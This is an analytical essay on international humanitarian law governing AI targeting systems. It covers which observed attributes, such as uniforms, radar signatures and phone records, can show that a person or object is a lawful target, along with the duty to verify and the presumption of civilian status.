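# Which attributes AI targeting systems may lawfully and ethically use to tell targets from civilians

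## Lawful targets, target profiles and the two meanings of discrimination

An AI targeting system marks people or objects for attack by matching data from sensors or intelligence sources against a set of attributes. An attribute is any property the system observes or infers, such as a radar signal, the outline of a tank, a uniform, a pattern of phone calls, or presence in a particular street at night. Armed forces already use such systems. Some are weapons that fire when they find a match. Others give a name or location to an officer, who decides what to do with it. The law of armed conflict, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law, governs what may count as grounds for attack.

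The word "discriminate" has two meanings in this debate. A weapon must discriminate in the sense of telling fighters from civilians, but it must not discriminate in the sense of treating people worse because of their race or sex. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses the first meaning when it discusses whether a weapon "can be used in a discriminate manner". *Target Profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes's paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, addresses the second when it warns that biased data could make people more likely to be targeted because of their race, gender or age.

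The word "distinction" also has two meanings in law. Henckaerts, in *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (2005), lists 161 rules. Rule 1 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times. Rule 88 forbids "adverse distinction" in applying the law, on grounds such as race, colour, sex, language, religion, political opinion or national origin. Characteristics of this kind are called protected traits. It is easiest to use "distinguish" to mean telling lawful targets from protected people and objects, and "discriminate" to mean treating people worse because of a protected trait.

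An attack can fail to distinguish targets from civilians without discriminating against any group, as when an army fires shells blindly into a mixed town. A targeting system that makes few errors overall may distinguish fairly well even if most of those errors fall on one ethnic minority.

### The basic rules and where they come from

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives, each of which has its own legal test. Attackers violate it most plainly by aiming at civilians. They also violate it through indiscriminate attacks, which are not aimed at a specific military objective, or use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. ("Indiscriminate" here has nothing to do with race.) According to the ICRC, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against enemy military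 vehicles without knowing what other objects could set it off carries out an indiscriminate attack. On that reading, the attack would be unlawful even if the weapon happened to hit a tank.

Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to the civilians and civilian objects around it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The comparison applies only when the target itself is lawful, so no military advantage makes it lawful to aim at a protected civilian.

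The duty to take precautions requires attackers to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Attackers must do what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Targeting software is used mainly for verification.

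These duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It covers international armed conflicts, chiefly wars between states. It does not apply to non-international conflicts, in which a government fights an organised armed group or such groups fight each other. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States signed without ratifying and Israel never signed. Those two countries have built some of the best-known AI targeting systems.

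Customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law, narrows this gap. Els Debuf, who headed the ICRC's project on the subject, said in remarks reported by the Charity & Security Network that a customary rule binds even a state that never formally accepted it, provided the practice behind it is widespread, representative and virtually uniform. Henckaerts lists distinction, proportionality, the duty to verify targets and the ban on adverse distinction as binding in both international and non-international armed conflicts. But the study did not test every treaty rule for customary status, so an argument that depends on the Protocol's exact wording does not automatically apply to a state outside it.

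### From data to a match

Article 36 divides the operation of any weapon that finds its own target into sensor, analysis and force. The sensor produces data about the surroundings. The analysis compares the data with a target profile, the set of attributes and limits that an observation must match before the system treats it as a target. If the data match, the weapon applies force at that time and place without a person looking at the data first.

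The oldest target profiles use very few attributes. An anti-personnel mine's entire profile may be any weight above 10 kilograms, which includes farmers and livestock as well as the enemy soldiers the designer meant to target. An anti-vehicle mine that needs 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a tractor can still trigger it. Designers can only use what the sensor can detect, so the profile is, in the words of Article 36, "always only an approximation of intent".

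More elaborate systems often turn an observation into numbers and compute a score for how well they fit the profile. An observation is a match if it scores above a threshold that people set beforehand. Raising the threshold reduces the number of bystanders matched by mistake, but it also makes the system miss more real targets.

Identifying an enemy air-defence radar by its signature is about the simplest case. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) uses the Harpy as its model, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a flying bomb that circles while it searches for a target. The crew launches it towards a defined area without needing to know where any radar is. It detects radar emissions, compares each with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on an emitter that matches, but aborts the attack if the radar goes silent before impact. The case is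 simple partly because an enemy air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, so its status hardly varies from one hour to the next. The weapon also directly senses the feature that puts the object in that category, its hostile emission. Even a perfect match doesn't show who is standing next to the radar, so whether the attack would be proportionate remains open.

Identifying lawful targets gets harder when the software has to rely on appearance. Sari's second model is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like and then compares camera images with what it has learned. In standard use, the aircrew assigns each bomb its target. Sari imagines a use in which the weapon itself searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns in unknown positions. It would then choose targets by learned visual features that stand in for the legally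 relevant ones, and its choice would be only as reliable as the link between the two. The ICRC makes a similar point with two examples. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that looks for the sonar signature, shape and course of a military submarine, but a weapon that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same model of truck carrying a fleeing family.

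People in towns are hard to classify because no sensor can directly detect membership of an armed force. A camera records shape, clothing and movement, and a phone network records who called whom and from where. From this data, the software must infer a legal status that depends on what someone is doing and sometimes on why. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them stays protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and loses protection while that participation lasts. A camera would record the same theft in both cases. Status can also change within seconds, as when a soldier becomes hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture). A sensor may not distinguish a soldier who is laying down a rifle and raising both hands from one who is about to aim it.

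The ICRC concludes from cases like these that it is hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations. The argument is about generalised profiles that people fix in advance, and it is strongest where fighters and civilians mix. Keeping civilians out of the area would remove much of the difficulty, but Article 36 points out that soldiers who are already hors de combat would still be in danger.

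Comparing target profiles requires three terms. The false-positive rate is the share of protected people or objects that the system wrongly marks as targets. Precision is the share of people or objects marked as targets that are lawful targets. The base rate is the share of the observed population that consists of lawful targets. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines. The more civilian vehicles there are in the area, the less likely the weapon is to hit a military one, so the same weapon with the same profile can have high precision in a desert and low precision on a ring road.

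### Weapons that fire and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense and the ICRC define it in nearly those terms, though states in the UN talks still disagree about which verbs to use. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to people. Sari gives two examples, neither of which applies force. The American Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and the Israeli Habsora reportedly cross-checks telecommunications, imagery and location data to suggest targets.

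The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a person or vehicle sets them off without any action by an operator. Sari excludes them because a mine typically just reacts to a trigger and does not select among possible targets. The ICRC's broader definition is more useful for a study of attributes, since a weight threshold is an attribute, and a notoriously poor one for telling targets from civilians.

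Human control over decision-support systems can be weaker than the definition suggests. Sari notes that some automated processes inform decisions that remain open, while others reduce the operator's role to confirming what the machine has proposed. An officer who quickly approves names from a list adds little to the attributes used to produce it. The distinction between these systems and autonomous weapons still matters because autonomous weapons fall under the special rules on weapons and strike without anyone approving the particular target. According to the ICRC, a human operator now supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, but the strike goes ahead unless that person stops it. A headquarters also has far more data and computing power than a munition can carry, which is why attributes such as phone patterns tend to appear in decision-support systems and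 radar or heat signatures in weapons.

### Who chooses the attributes, and when

Sari shows from NATO doctrine that target selection is a long process of narrowing down options, most of which happens before any weapon is launched. Talk of a machine "selecting" a target obscures this by suggesting a single moment of choice.

In planned operations, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, first approves the sets of targets that may enter the process. The commander issues guidance, and intelligence staff look for people and objects that fit it. They describe each candidate, work out its function and significance, and enter it on a Candidate Target List. Others check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Reviewers then carry out a formal validation, asking whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would respect the rules of engagement. The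 candidate may go on the Joint Target List, a list of restricted targets or the No-Strike List. Commanders then rank the validated targets and approve some of them for attack. Finally, the unit about to fire carries out positive identification, establishing with reasonable certainty that what it is about to attack is the validated target. When targets turn up unexpectedly, staff do the same work in a much shorter sequence, sometimes within a single team.

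Software now helps at every stage, from discovery to execution, but according to Sari no existing system automates the whole process. Project Maven works mainly on discovery. Habsora reportedly supports validation, for instance by checking that a flagged phone number is at the same place as a given address. The attributes used early on determine which people later reviewers see. Those reviewers can reject a wrong candidate, but they may have only the flagged phone number and its neighbours to judge by.

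An autonomous weapon takes over near the end of the targeting process. By the time the Harpy does so, people have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, built the library of signatures and fixed how certain a match must be. The weapon applies those choices to whatever it detects. Sari concludes that neither identifying nor selecting targets is fully automatic, even in a truly autonomous weapon. This matters for responsibility because people chose the attributes in advance, with time to think.

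Legal opinion is divided on whether that earlier work can satisfy the law. The ICRC holds that only people may judge the lawfulness of an attack. Since an autonomous weapon strikes without a further human decision once activated, its users must make that judgement beforehand for every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to the specific person or object under attack, and at activation there is none to examine. If so, either every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states maintain, or the machine carries out part of the verification.

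Sari seems to be right about timing, though the ICRC's proposed limits do narrow the gap. If a weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, for a short time, in a small area without civilians, a judgement made in advance will come close to covering each strike. But it still cannot identify the individual object. Approving mobile rocket launchers as a class does not establish whether a particular object detected by the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Unless a supervising operator intervenes, that identification depends entirely on the attributes in the weapon's profile.

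## Attributes that make a person or object a lawful target

Few of the attributes in a target profile are themselves grounds for attack. Under the law of armed conflict, people become lawful targets by belonging to a state's armed forces or an organised armed group, or by taking a direct part in hostilities. An object becomes a lawful target if it contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it would give the attacker a military advantage. These are defining attributes. Nearly everything a sensor or database records, such as clothing, heat, a rifle, a route or a phone call, is an evidential attribute, which only changes how likely it is that a defining attribute is present.

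A person's appearance does not always match their legal status. A farmer in an army-surplus jacket is still a civilian, and an infantryman asleep in a tracksuit is still someone the enemy may lawfully attack. The value of evidence also depends on the place. A camouflage jacket is strong evidence that its wearer is a soldier when he is in a trench, but very weak evidence in a town where market traders sell them. Membership of the army has the same legal effect in both places.

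Inferring who the enemy is from clothes and behaviour isn't wrong in itself. Soldiers have always done it, and software has no other way to identify the enemy. The problem starts when people treat a clue that someone may be a fighter as sufficient reason to target them. For example, an analyst notices that fighters often visit a certain house, and a programmer makes visits to the house an input. Some months later, a decision-support system is listing people because they visited, and nobody is asking whether each of them belongs to the armed group.

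### Members of a state's armed forces

Membership of a state's armed forces is the simplest ground for treating a person as a lawful target because each state's own law settles who belongs. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) explains that members normally serve in permanent units with uniforms, insignia and equipment, and that they are not civilians whatever job they do there. What they are doing at the time does not matter either, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives the examples of soldiers queuing for a meal, relaxing or sleeping. It also reprints a 2003 rules card that allowed American troops in Iraq to shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who saw them and merely stared. A system that looks for members of an army therefore does not legally need to detect a threat.

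A targeting system needs to detect membership in the armed forces, and a uniform is imperfect evidence of it. Armed police and border guards may dress much like soldiers and drive similar vehicles, but they count as armed forces only if the state has incorporated them or in practice uses them as such. Soldiers, including reservists, become civilians again when they leave active duty and return to civilian life. A reservist who has done so may still have army boots and former comrades' phone numbers, and may still be listed on an outdated roster.

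The absence of a uniform proves even less. The Geneva Conventions require militias to wear a distinctive sign and carry arms openly, but the ICRC reads these as conditions for prisoner-of-war status after capture. A militia member who hides among civilians may lose that status without becoming a civilian. Carrying arms openly helps define a person's status only in the rare case of a *levée en masse*, when the inhabitants of unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader without having had time to organise.

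Some leaders are lawful targets even if they have never worn a uniform. Under the Department of Defense's interpretation, an enemy could lawfully attack a president or prime minister who has operational command of the armed forces, but not a monarch whose role is ceremonial. A camera could not distinguish between them by appearance.

### Members of armed groups

Groups that fight governments rarely issue identity cards. People join them by choice, under compulsion or through clan ties, and many groups have political and charitable branches alongside their fighters. Treaty law does not define who belongs to such a group, and two influential answers differ widely.

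The ICRC treats a person as a member of an organised armed group, for targeting purposes, only if he or she has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities by preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Someone whom the group has recruited, trained and equipped for that role qualifies even before a first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not qualify, and neither do people who smuggle or make weapons outside a specific operation. They remain civilians, although working near fighters puts them at greater risk of incidental harm. The ICRC expressly rejects basing membership on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse".

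A uniform, a distinctive sign or certain weapons may indicate that a person has a combat function. Conduct may also indicate it, such as repeatedly taking part in attacks in circumstances that point to a lasting role. Such conduct takes time to observe, so an autonomous weapon that has a person in view for a few seconds cannot observe a continuous function. A decision-support system with months of records might be able to, provided the records show hostile acts and not just whom the person associates with.

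The Department of Defense defines membership in an armed group more broadly than the ICRC does. It reasons that members share the group's hostile intent and that the group can give any of them a combat role at any time. It therefore counts people as members if they formally belong to the group or are so integrated that they function as members. Signs of functional membership include following the group's directions, fighting for it often or intensively, and doing work similar to combat, combat support or "combat service support" in a state's army. Combat service support includes much of the work of supply. Mere sympathisers do not count as members. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts this approach with the ICRC's and points out that the ICRC is a private international organisation, whereas the Department's approach comes from a state that had been at war for more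 than fifteen years.

The Department of Defense also lists information that might indicate formal membership. Some of it is direct, such as a rank, an oath of loyalty, a body marking or a name on a membership list. Because members often hide their ties, the list also includes entering safehouses and training camps closed to outsiders, traveling along clandestine routes, and traveling with members in remote areas or during operations. Several of these activities are attractive inputs for a targeting system because it can extract them from location data.

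These indicators are also risky. *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, an article on the American law and security site Just Security, finds the wider membership test broadly reasonable but objects to these indicators. The Manual supports them with American court cases about whether the government could keep detaining men at Guantánamo Bay. A state may detain some civilians because they threaten security, so a fact that justifies detention does not necessarily justify killing. The courts also tended to defer to the government, and their cases concerned al-Qaeda and its allies. One court considered a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence of membership, but where an armed group governs a whole district, civilians may have no other guesthouse to stay in.

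This objection seems right, and it applies with more force to software than to an officer reading a file. The Department of Defense says its indicators *might* show membership, so even on the American view they are only evidence of it. An officer can ask why a particular traveller took the smugglers' road, but a model trained to score use of that road will give a fighter and a trader the same points for taking it.

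The two approaches also differ over how someone stops being a target. For the ICRC, protection returns when a person gives up the combat function. The Department of Defense requires a clear break, such as a formal renunciation or entry into a reconciliation programme, and expects the former member to demonstrate it. It counts the passage of time only alongside other signs. Just Security objects that someone still living under the group's control may be unable to swear an oath to the government, and warns that forces could strike on the basis of old intelligence. For a decision-support system, this raises the question of how long an attribute should count, since an entry marked "member" in 2022 is weak evidence of a person's status in 2026 unless someone has rechecked it.

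### Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are committing specific hostile acts. The ICRC sets three criteria, and an act must meet all of them to remove this protection.

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. Sabotage, clearing the enemy's mines and tapping its high command's communications all pass. Refusing to act as an informant does not.
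2. **Direct causation.** The act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or form an integral part of a concrete military operation that does so. Planting a roadside bomb is direct, while assembling and storing it in a workshop is not.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another. An ordinary bank robbery fails this test however many people the robbers shoot.

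Much of the difficulty lies in judging direct causation, because the same movements can be direct participation in one case and not in another. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. One who drives it from a factory to a port is not, though the truck itself is a lawful target and the attacker must count the driver's likely death as civilian harm. A system that measured participation by distance from the fighting would misclassify both a civilian preparing food beside the front line, whose support is indirect, and one operating a drone from far away, who participates directly.

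Experts whom the ICRC consulted discussed a woman who kept peeking into a building where troops had taken cover. She was showing their position to the attacking force, so her glances were part of the attack. A camera would have shown an unarmed civilian looking through a doorway.

The third criterion, nexus, excludes a good deal of violence. Civilians who shoot at soldiers to stop them from looting, raping or murdering are defending themselves, not taking part in hostilities. Refugees who block a road may hold up an armoured column without taking part in hostilities, but civilians who block the same road to help insurgents escape may be taking part. The test is the objective purpose of the act, which an observer has to infer from the circumstances.

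Under the treaties, civilians lose protection "for such time" as they participate. The ICRC counts preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it as participation. Loading bombs onto an aircraft counts even if the aircraft will not take off until the next day. Participation ends once the person has physically separated from the operation, for instance by hiding the weapon and going back to other work.

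A civilian can lose and regain protection repeatedly, which lawyers call the "revolving door". The ICRC defends this, arguing that even repeated past participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Israel's High Court of Justice, however, held in 2006 that a person who has joined a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts may be attacked during the short rests between them. The US Department of Defense also denies revolving-door protection to people who have not permanently stopped participating. On the ICRC's view, if a decision-support system identifies a man who planted a bomb last week, he may be treated as a criminal suspect but not attacked, unless there is also evidence of a continuous combat function or a new hostile act.

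### Objects that are military objectives

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Nature means what an object inherently is, as with tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars. A hill may qualify as a military objective by location because of the ground it commands. Purpose means intended future use, so a bridge may qualify when enemy forces are about to cross it. A hotel becomes a military objective by use while troops are staying there.

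Only an object's nature is stable enough for a target profile that people fix before an autonomous weapon starts searching. An object's use can change while its shape stays the same. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front, which contributes to military action only during that use. Purpose is even less suitable, because it depends on what the enemy intends, and the signs of intention are too varied to list in advance. A profile can include a location as map coordinates, but the military value of holding a hill, for example, may change within days.

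An object's nature meets only part of the test for a lawful target. A tank's shape shows what kind of object it is, but attacking it must also offer a military advantage. A burnt-out tank may keep enough of its outline to produce a match while offering no such advantage. The stability of an object's nature is still a sound reason to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC proposes, but a match alone doesn't prove that an object is a lawful target.

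Decision-support systems can be used for a wider range of targets, because people can check the present use of a hotel or truck before an attack. They are also more likely to encounter objects whose status as military objectives is disputed. The Department of Defense records that belligerents have regarded oil refineries, pipelines and storage sites as military objectives, and cites the 1999 NATO campaign, which destroyed or significantly damaged every refinery in Yugoslavia. Software can recognise a refinery from the air fairly easily, but this does not establish whether the refinery makes an effective contribution to military action, which depends on where its fuel goes.

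### Attributes that rule out an attack

Some attributes make an attack unlawful even when the person or object would otherwise be a lawful target. Nobody may attack a soldier who is hors de combat, for example through surrender or wounds, even though that soldier still belongs to the army. Medical and religious personnel of the armed forces are also protected, whether or not they wear a uniform. Hospitals, places of worship and cultural property have special protection beyond what they have as civilian objects. According to the ICRC's online casebook, attackers may set this special protection aside only in specific circumstances and under strict requirements.

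According to the ICRC, medical and religious personnel lose their protection if they commit hostile or harmful acts outside their role, and people hors de combat lose theirs if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

Scoring systems handle signs of surrender badly. Suppose software adds points for a uniform, a rifle and a position in an enemy trench, then subtracts some for raised hands. A soldier surrendering in full kit could still score above the threshold for attack. It is unlawful to shoot soldiers who have surrendered, however strong the evidence that they belong to the enemy, so a sign of surrender has to rule out an attack whatever the score.

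A veto helps only if the system can recognise the sign, and surrender has no agreed form. The ICRC notes that Belgium, France and Cameroon treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Wounded people are even harder to recognise, because they may lie motionless, make confused gestures from pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines for help. An autonomous weapon trained to classify movement towards its own side as an advance would fire on a wounded person crawling for help. The ICRC adds that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury against people, particularly in swarms, could amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so that no one survives. This is one reason it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

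The red cross and red crescent are also evidence of protected status. The protection comes from the medical role, so a field hospital with no emblem on its roof is equally protected. If a system finds no emblem, that is very weak evidence that a site is unprotected.

### What common attributes can show

The table takes attributes that targeting systems use or could use and sets out how far each one goes.

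| Attribute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform or insignia | Probable membership of an armed force | Whether the wearer is a medic or chaplain, or has surrendered |
| Name on a membership list | A formal tie when someone wrote the list | Whether the person has left since, or ever had a fighting role |
| Openly carried rifle | The means to fight | Which side the carrier is on, if any |
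| Firing a weapon | Often a hostile act in progress | Whether the shooter is fighting for a party, robbing a bank or defending a home |
| Radar emission | A working air-defence radar, if the signature library is sound | Who is standing next to it |
| Shape of a tank or warship | An object that is military by nature | Whether it is a decoy, a wreck or already in friendly hands |
| Shape of a truck | The type of vehicle | Whether soldiers or a family are using it today |
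| Location | Opportunity, and possible contact with fighters | What the person does there, or whether they could leave |
| Heat shape | A warm body of roughly human size | Anything about legal status |
| Gait | Speed, direction, perhaps a load or an injury | Intention |
| Phone contacts | A link between two handsets | Who held them, what they discussed, or why |
| Travel with fighters | Association, and sometimes membership | Whether the traveller has a combat role or had any choice |
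| Raised hands or a white flag | Possible surrender, and so a reason to hold fire | When absent, that the person is still able and willing to fight |

Combining attributes helps only when each adds new information. Heat shape, height and gait may all come from a single camera, and together they show little more than that an adult is walking. Article 36 argued in a 2019 policy note, *Targeting People*, that detecting a firearm would not be enough to classify its holder as a valid target, even together with data on attire, gestures, height and location. That seems too strong for a front line that civilians have left, where a person with a rifle and an enemy uniform in an enemy trench is very probably an enemy soldier. Even there, the soldier may be wounded or surrendering. The argument seems sound for a village, where an armed man might be a guard or a farmer.

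### Hard cases

Carrying or firing a weapon does not by itself make a person a lawful target. In some countries wedding guests fire into the air to celebrate, and a drone overhead would record a crowd of men, several of them armed and shooting. Hunters look similar, with camouflage, long guns and slow movement through woodland. None of these people meets the three criteria for direct participation in hostilities, since their shots are not designed to harm a party to the conflict. Most of the attributes that would identify them as civilians are unlikely to appear in a target profile, such as musicians and children at a wedding, or dogs and the opening of the deer season for hunters. If a profile lists only signs of hostility, a system using it cannot take this evidence into account.

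To judge whether a civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target, an observer needs to know whom the theft is for. The ICRC holds that stealing military equipment for private use lacks a belligerent nexus, and almost all its experts agreed that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. An observer can sometimes establish what the act is designed to do, since insurgents may be waiting outside with a lorry, or the raid may coincide with an attack on the gate. A decision-support system could bring such facts together for an officer, but an autonomous weapon that reacts to a figure carrying a crate could not. The ICRC's two examples, theft for profit and theft for the enemy, also overlap when a thief sells the rifles to insurgents, and lawyers could argue about whether that raid was designed to help the insurgents or just to find a buyer. If doubt remains,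 the law presumes that the thief is protected.

A soldier who lowers a rifle presents the opposite problem, because he clearly belongs to the enemy army but may be either surrendering or aiming. A human combatant may also misread the movement, but can shout an order or observe what the rest of the unit is doing. An uncrewed weapon could in principle wait longer than a frightened infantryman, since no one on its side dies if it wrongly holds fire and is destroyed. That is a good reason to build in a delay, but the weapon may still misinterpret the gesture when the delay ends.

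Disability can make harmless behaviour look hostile. A blind man unfolding a white cane may appear to be drawing a weapon. A deaf woman may walk on after soldiers order her to stop. Someone with an intellectual disability may run towards the fighting out of excitement. None of these acts is hostile, so none makes the person a lawful target. The error lies entirely in misreading the evidence. About one person in six has a disability, and war raises the share. Soldiers at a checkpoint make the same mistake, but they can learn on the spot what a white cane is. An AI system will tend to classify people who use canes, crutches or wheelchairs as abnormal if developers leave them out of the examples that teach it "normal" civilian movement.

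Better sensors would not settle whether a cook is a lawful target. A soldier who cooks for a state's army is a member of it, and the enemy may attack that soldier at any time, while a civilian contractor cooking in the same kitchen remains a civilian. For a cook in an armed group, the answer depends on which legal test the attacker applies. The ICRC treats feeding fighters as indirect support, so the cook stays protected unless he or she also takes a direct part in hostilities. Under the test in the Department of Defense's Manual, the cook may count as a member for doing the work of combat service support. Just Security objects that the Manual has no exception even for people who only loosely support the group, for example by providing food, and that this leaves them worse off than contractors who do the same for a state. Even if a decision-support system identified the cook correctly, whether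 to put the cook on the target list would depend on which test someone had chosen before the software ran.

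## How sure an attacker must be

Evidence that someone is a fighter is sufficient grounds for attack if a reasonable attacker, with the same information and after every feasible check, would conclude that this particular person is a lawful target. The same test applies to objects, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The states that drafted Additional Protocol I in the 1970s argued about this and did not settle it. Commanders have worked without an agreed standard ever since, but a targeting system can't run without a cut-off, so somebody has to choose one.

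### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol requires anyone planning or ordering an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. This duty applies whether the target is a person or an object. It binds anyone with discretion over the attack, which Britain interprets to include everyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

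Attackers must make every feasible effort to verify a target. The ICRC had proposed that they should "ensure" they had identified their objectives correctly, but states rejected this as unrealistic. Someone who checks properly and still makes a mistake has therefore not broken the rule. How much checking is feasible depends partly on the danger to the troops who would have to collect more information and on the other demands on surveillance aircraft. A headquarters reviewing a list of people to target next week can check far more than an infantryman under fire, so an attribute that is enough for the infantryman may not be enough for the headquarters.

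Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and individuating it, which means confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information describes. A decision-support system might flag a man because his phone has often been near an armed group's rocket-launching site.

Analysts gathering information about the man and the place would want to know whether he farms the next field and whether his visits coincided with launches. In its 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, the ICRC treated a complete lack of information about a military objective as a bar to attack.

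Assessing reliability means asking how precisely the phone was located, how old the records are, and whether the group could have planted them. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. A risk score computed from the man's phone records would not be independent of those records.

Legal characterisation applies the tests for membership and direct participation to the facts. Standing near a launch site satisfies neither test, so analysts need evidence of what the person does there.

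Individuation concerns who is carrying the phone now. If the man has lent it to his brother, the strike will kill the wrong person even if all the earlier work was correct. Norway's manual requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

Armed forces can identify an object well but neglect to establish whether it is a lawful target. Sari cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who observed that a formal "positive identification" may rest on a single intelligence source that provides no evidence on that question. For example, a phone signal can accurately locate a handset without showing that its owner fights.

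The duty also continues until the attack begins. The Danish and Norwegian manuals make clear that putting a name on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved away. This supports Sari's view that nobody can complete verification when activating an autonomous weapon.

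### A judgement about each target

Courts have asked for evidence about the particular target rather than the class it seemed to belong to. Sari draws on three cases. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was no defence. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. They required a case-by-case distinction based on the status of the people targeted in each incident. In the 2006 *Targeted Killings* case, Israel's Supreme Court demanded "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of the civilian the army proposed to attack, and called the army's burden heavy.

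These rulings limit how a targeting system can use location. Someone's presence in a district full of fighters mainly describes the district, since it is equally true of every baker and schoolteacher who lives there. Raising every resident's score because of their address therefore doesn't help the system tell which of them are fighters.

The rulings don't forbid generalising. A gunner who recognises a tank by its outline is also generalising, because things with that outline are usually tanks. The attacker still needs evidence about the particular object or person that is strong enough to support a conclusion. A match with a target profile can be such evidence, but it is weaker the more often harmless people and objects in the same place also match.

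### What the law does with doubt

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt about whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) uses the negotiating records to show that delegates rejected amendments that would have made the rule on persons more precise. One, from Belgium and the United Kingdom, would have kept the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose the person was about to commit a hostile act. Some delegates also wanted an exception for objects near the front line, because they feared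 soldiers would ignore a presumption that put them in danger.

The ICRC and individual states differ on how sure an attacker must be. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls for an attacker to seek more information even if there is "only slight doubt". Sari notes that many reject this standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, while Norway asks whether the person or object is more likely than not a lawful target. The United Kingdom applies the presumption of civilian status only when doubt is substantial, and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. That duty carries less weight when the weapon is uncrewed, and less still when an officer is reading a target list far from the fighting.

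In *Galić* (2003), a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. This "reasonable attacker" standard is objective, since it depends on what a sensible person in that position would have concluded.

### The American revision of July 2023

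The US Department of Defense long denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than is possible in war and might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Critics called this a plain error, and the Department changed its Law of War Manual in July 2023. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries on Articles of War, a website of the US Military Academy at West Point, compares the old and new wording. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, and "mere speculation" is not enough. For example, the Department says that a man of military age about whom nothing else is known is not a lawful target, although age and sex may be relevant alongside other information.

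The revision still permits attacks despite "some doubt". Commanders must honestly believe that the target is a military objective, act in good faith on the information available, and take feasible precautions to verify the target. The first precaution the Department lists is to review how accurate and reliable that information is. The Department expressly declines to set a fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage.

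Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, objected in Articles of War that a presumption means little until people know what it takes to rebut it. Jurors told to presume a defendant innocent, for example, also need to know how much proof the prosecution must bring. Corn also pointed out that good faith usually describes a state of mind, whereas reasonableness depends on the facts, so a commander could sincerely believe something that no reasonable commander would.

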